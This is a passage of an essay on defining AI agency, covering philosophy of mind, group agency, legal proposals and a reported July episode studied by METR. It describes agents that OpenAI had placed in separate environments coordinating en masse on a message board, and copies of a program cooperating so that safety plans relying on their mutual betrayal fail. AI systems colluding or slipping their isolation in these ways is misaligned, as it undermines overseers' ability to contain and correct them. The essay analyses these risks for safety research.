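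Sen Sharma and colleagues' results suggest we should include the text as well. If a model keeps rereading its goal from the text, then a copy without its text has lost the goal. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers similarly argued in 1998 that when Otto, a man with a failing memory, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, the notebook is part of his mind. A system's saved notes have much the same role. Its tools are more like Bohr's stick, since including or excluding them doesn't change what the system is trying to do.

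The group as a whole might also count as an agent. It had coordinators and a division of labour, it pursued the same aim for days while members came and went, and METR thinks it achieved things that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have achieved alone. List and Pettit would also ask whether it formed judgments and kept them reasonably consistent. It did worse at this than the museum committee. Agents could object to one another's plans, but the group had no settled procedure for making decisions, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. It may have been a weak group agent. Its members could still be agents too, just as Ana and her committee can both be agents.

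Arbel and colleagues approach the question through the law. Courts need to connect each action of an AI with a human who may be responsible for it. They may also need to penalise an AI system directly, which will deter it only if the penalty falls on something with stable goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that no model, running copy or thread of conversation reliably corresponds to one set of goals. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued. The systems in charge would have good reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would lose their money and fail. In time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent.

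This proposal would create agents that the law could recognise, so we can't use it to count the agents that existed in July. An instrumentalist may conclude that we count agents in whatever way suits our purpose. A realist can reply that a company with coherent goals would really have them, even though a law had led to its creation. We can explain most of what happened in July by looking at individual runs and their texts, but we need the group to explain how so many runs came to work on the same project.

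### Does AI safety need a definition?

Much practical safety work can proceed without settling any of this. METR tried to find out what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid anything, and none of these questions depends on a definition of agency. On one view, "agent" names a cluster of properties that often occur together, such as planning, adapting to setbacks and keeping to a goal. Some systems have nearly all of them and others only a few. Engineers could study and contain a system without deciding whether it is an agent, just as doctors treat patients without a sharp definition of disease.

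One reply is that the current theory of agency is defective, and that leaving the word vague won't fix it. Much of the theory describes a single decision maker with fixed goals and a clear boundary. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and is made of parts that could be altered or copied. Levine's discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this can matter. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Classical theory therefore predicts betrayal when they play only once. But if each player is a program that can read the other's code and follows the rule "cooperate if and only if the other program is identical to this one", two copies will cooperate, and neither can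 be exploited. A safety plan that relied on AI systems to betray one another could fail for this reason.

Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure both. He points out that the same drone could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map shows a motorway as the customer's address. This is a good reason to want a better theory of goals and beliefs, but a weaker one for drawing a sharp line between agents and everything else, since a measure could come in degrees. Beard's complaint about treating the perfect maximiser as the real agent also counts against the theory of agency more than against the word "agent".

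Another worry is that people who think only in terms of agents will overlook other things that shape the future. Levine describes how companies could hand decisions to systems that nobody understands because rivals that do so are winning. He adds that institutions serve human interests partly because they are made up of people, so their aims may drift as AI systems replace the staff. People could lose control this way even if no system had the goal of taking it. Everitt and colleagues also mention the suggestion that language models may not be best understood as agents. In July, a search for systems with dangerous goals would have found several hundred worth stopping, but such a search could miss these other risks.

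The remaining proposal is to divide agency into parts and treat each separately. Lassiter and Bent use five: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intention over time. People who disagree about whether a system is an agent could still agree on how well it does on each. Developers might also choose which of these properties to build in, and Everitt and colleagues think that being able to choose more precisely could make systems much safer. For example, one system could draft a plan without being able to act, another could check it, and a person could decide whether to carry it out.

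Considering a system's properties separately seems more useful than arguing over a single definition, but properties that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A very persistent system may do little damage until someone gives it tools and lets it run unsupervised. Separate systems can also combine in ways that their designers did not intend. OpenAI had put each of its agents in a separate environment, but a few hours after the first message appeared on a message board, more than 50 of them were using it.
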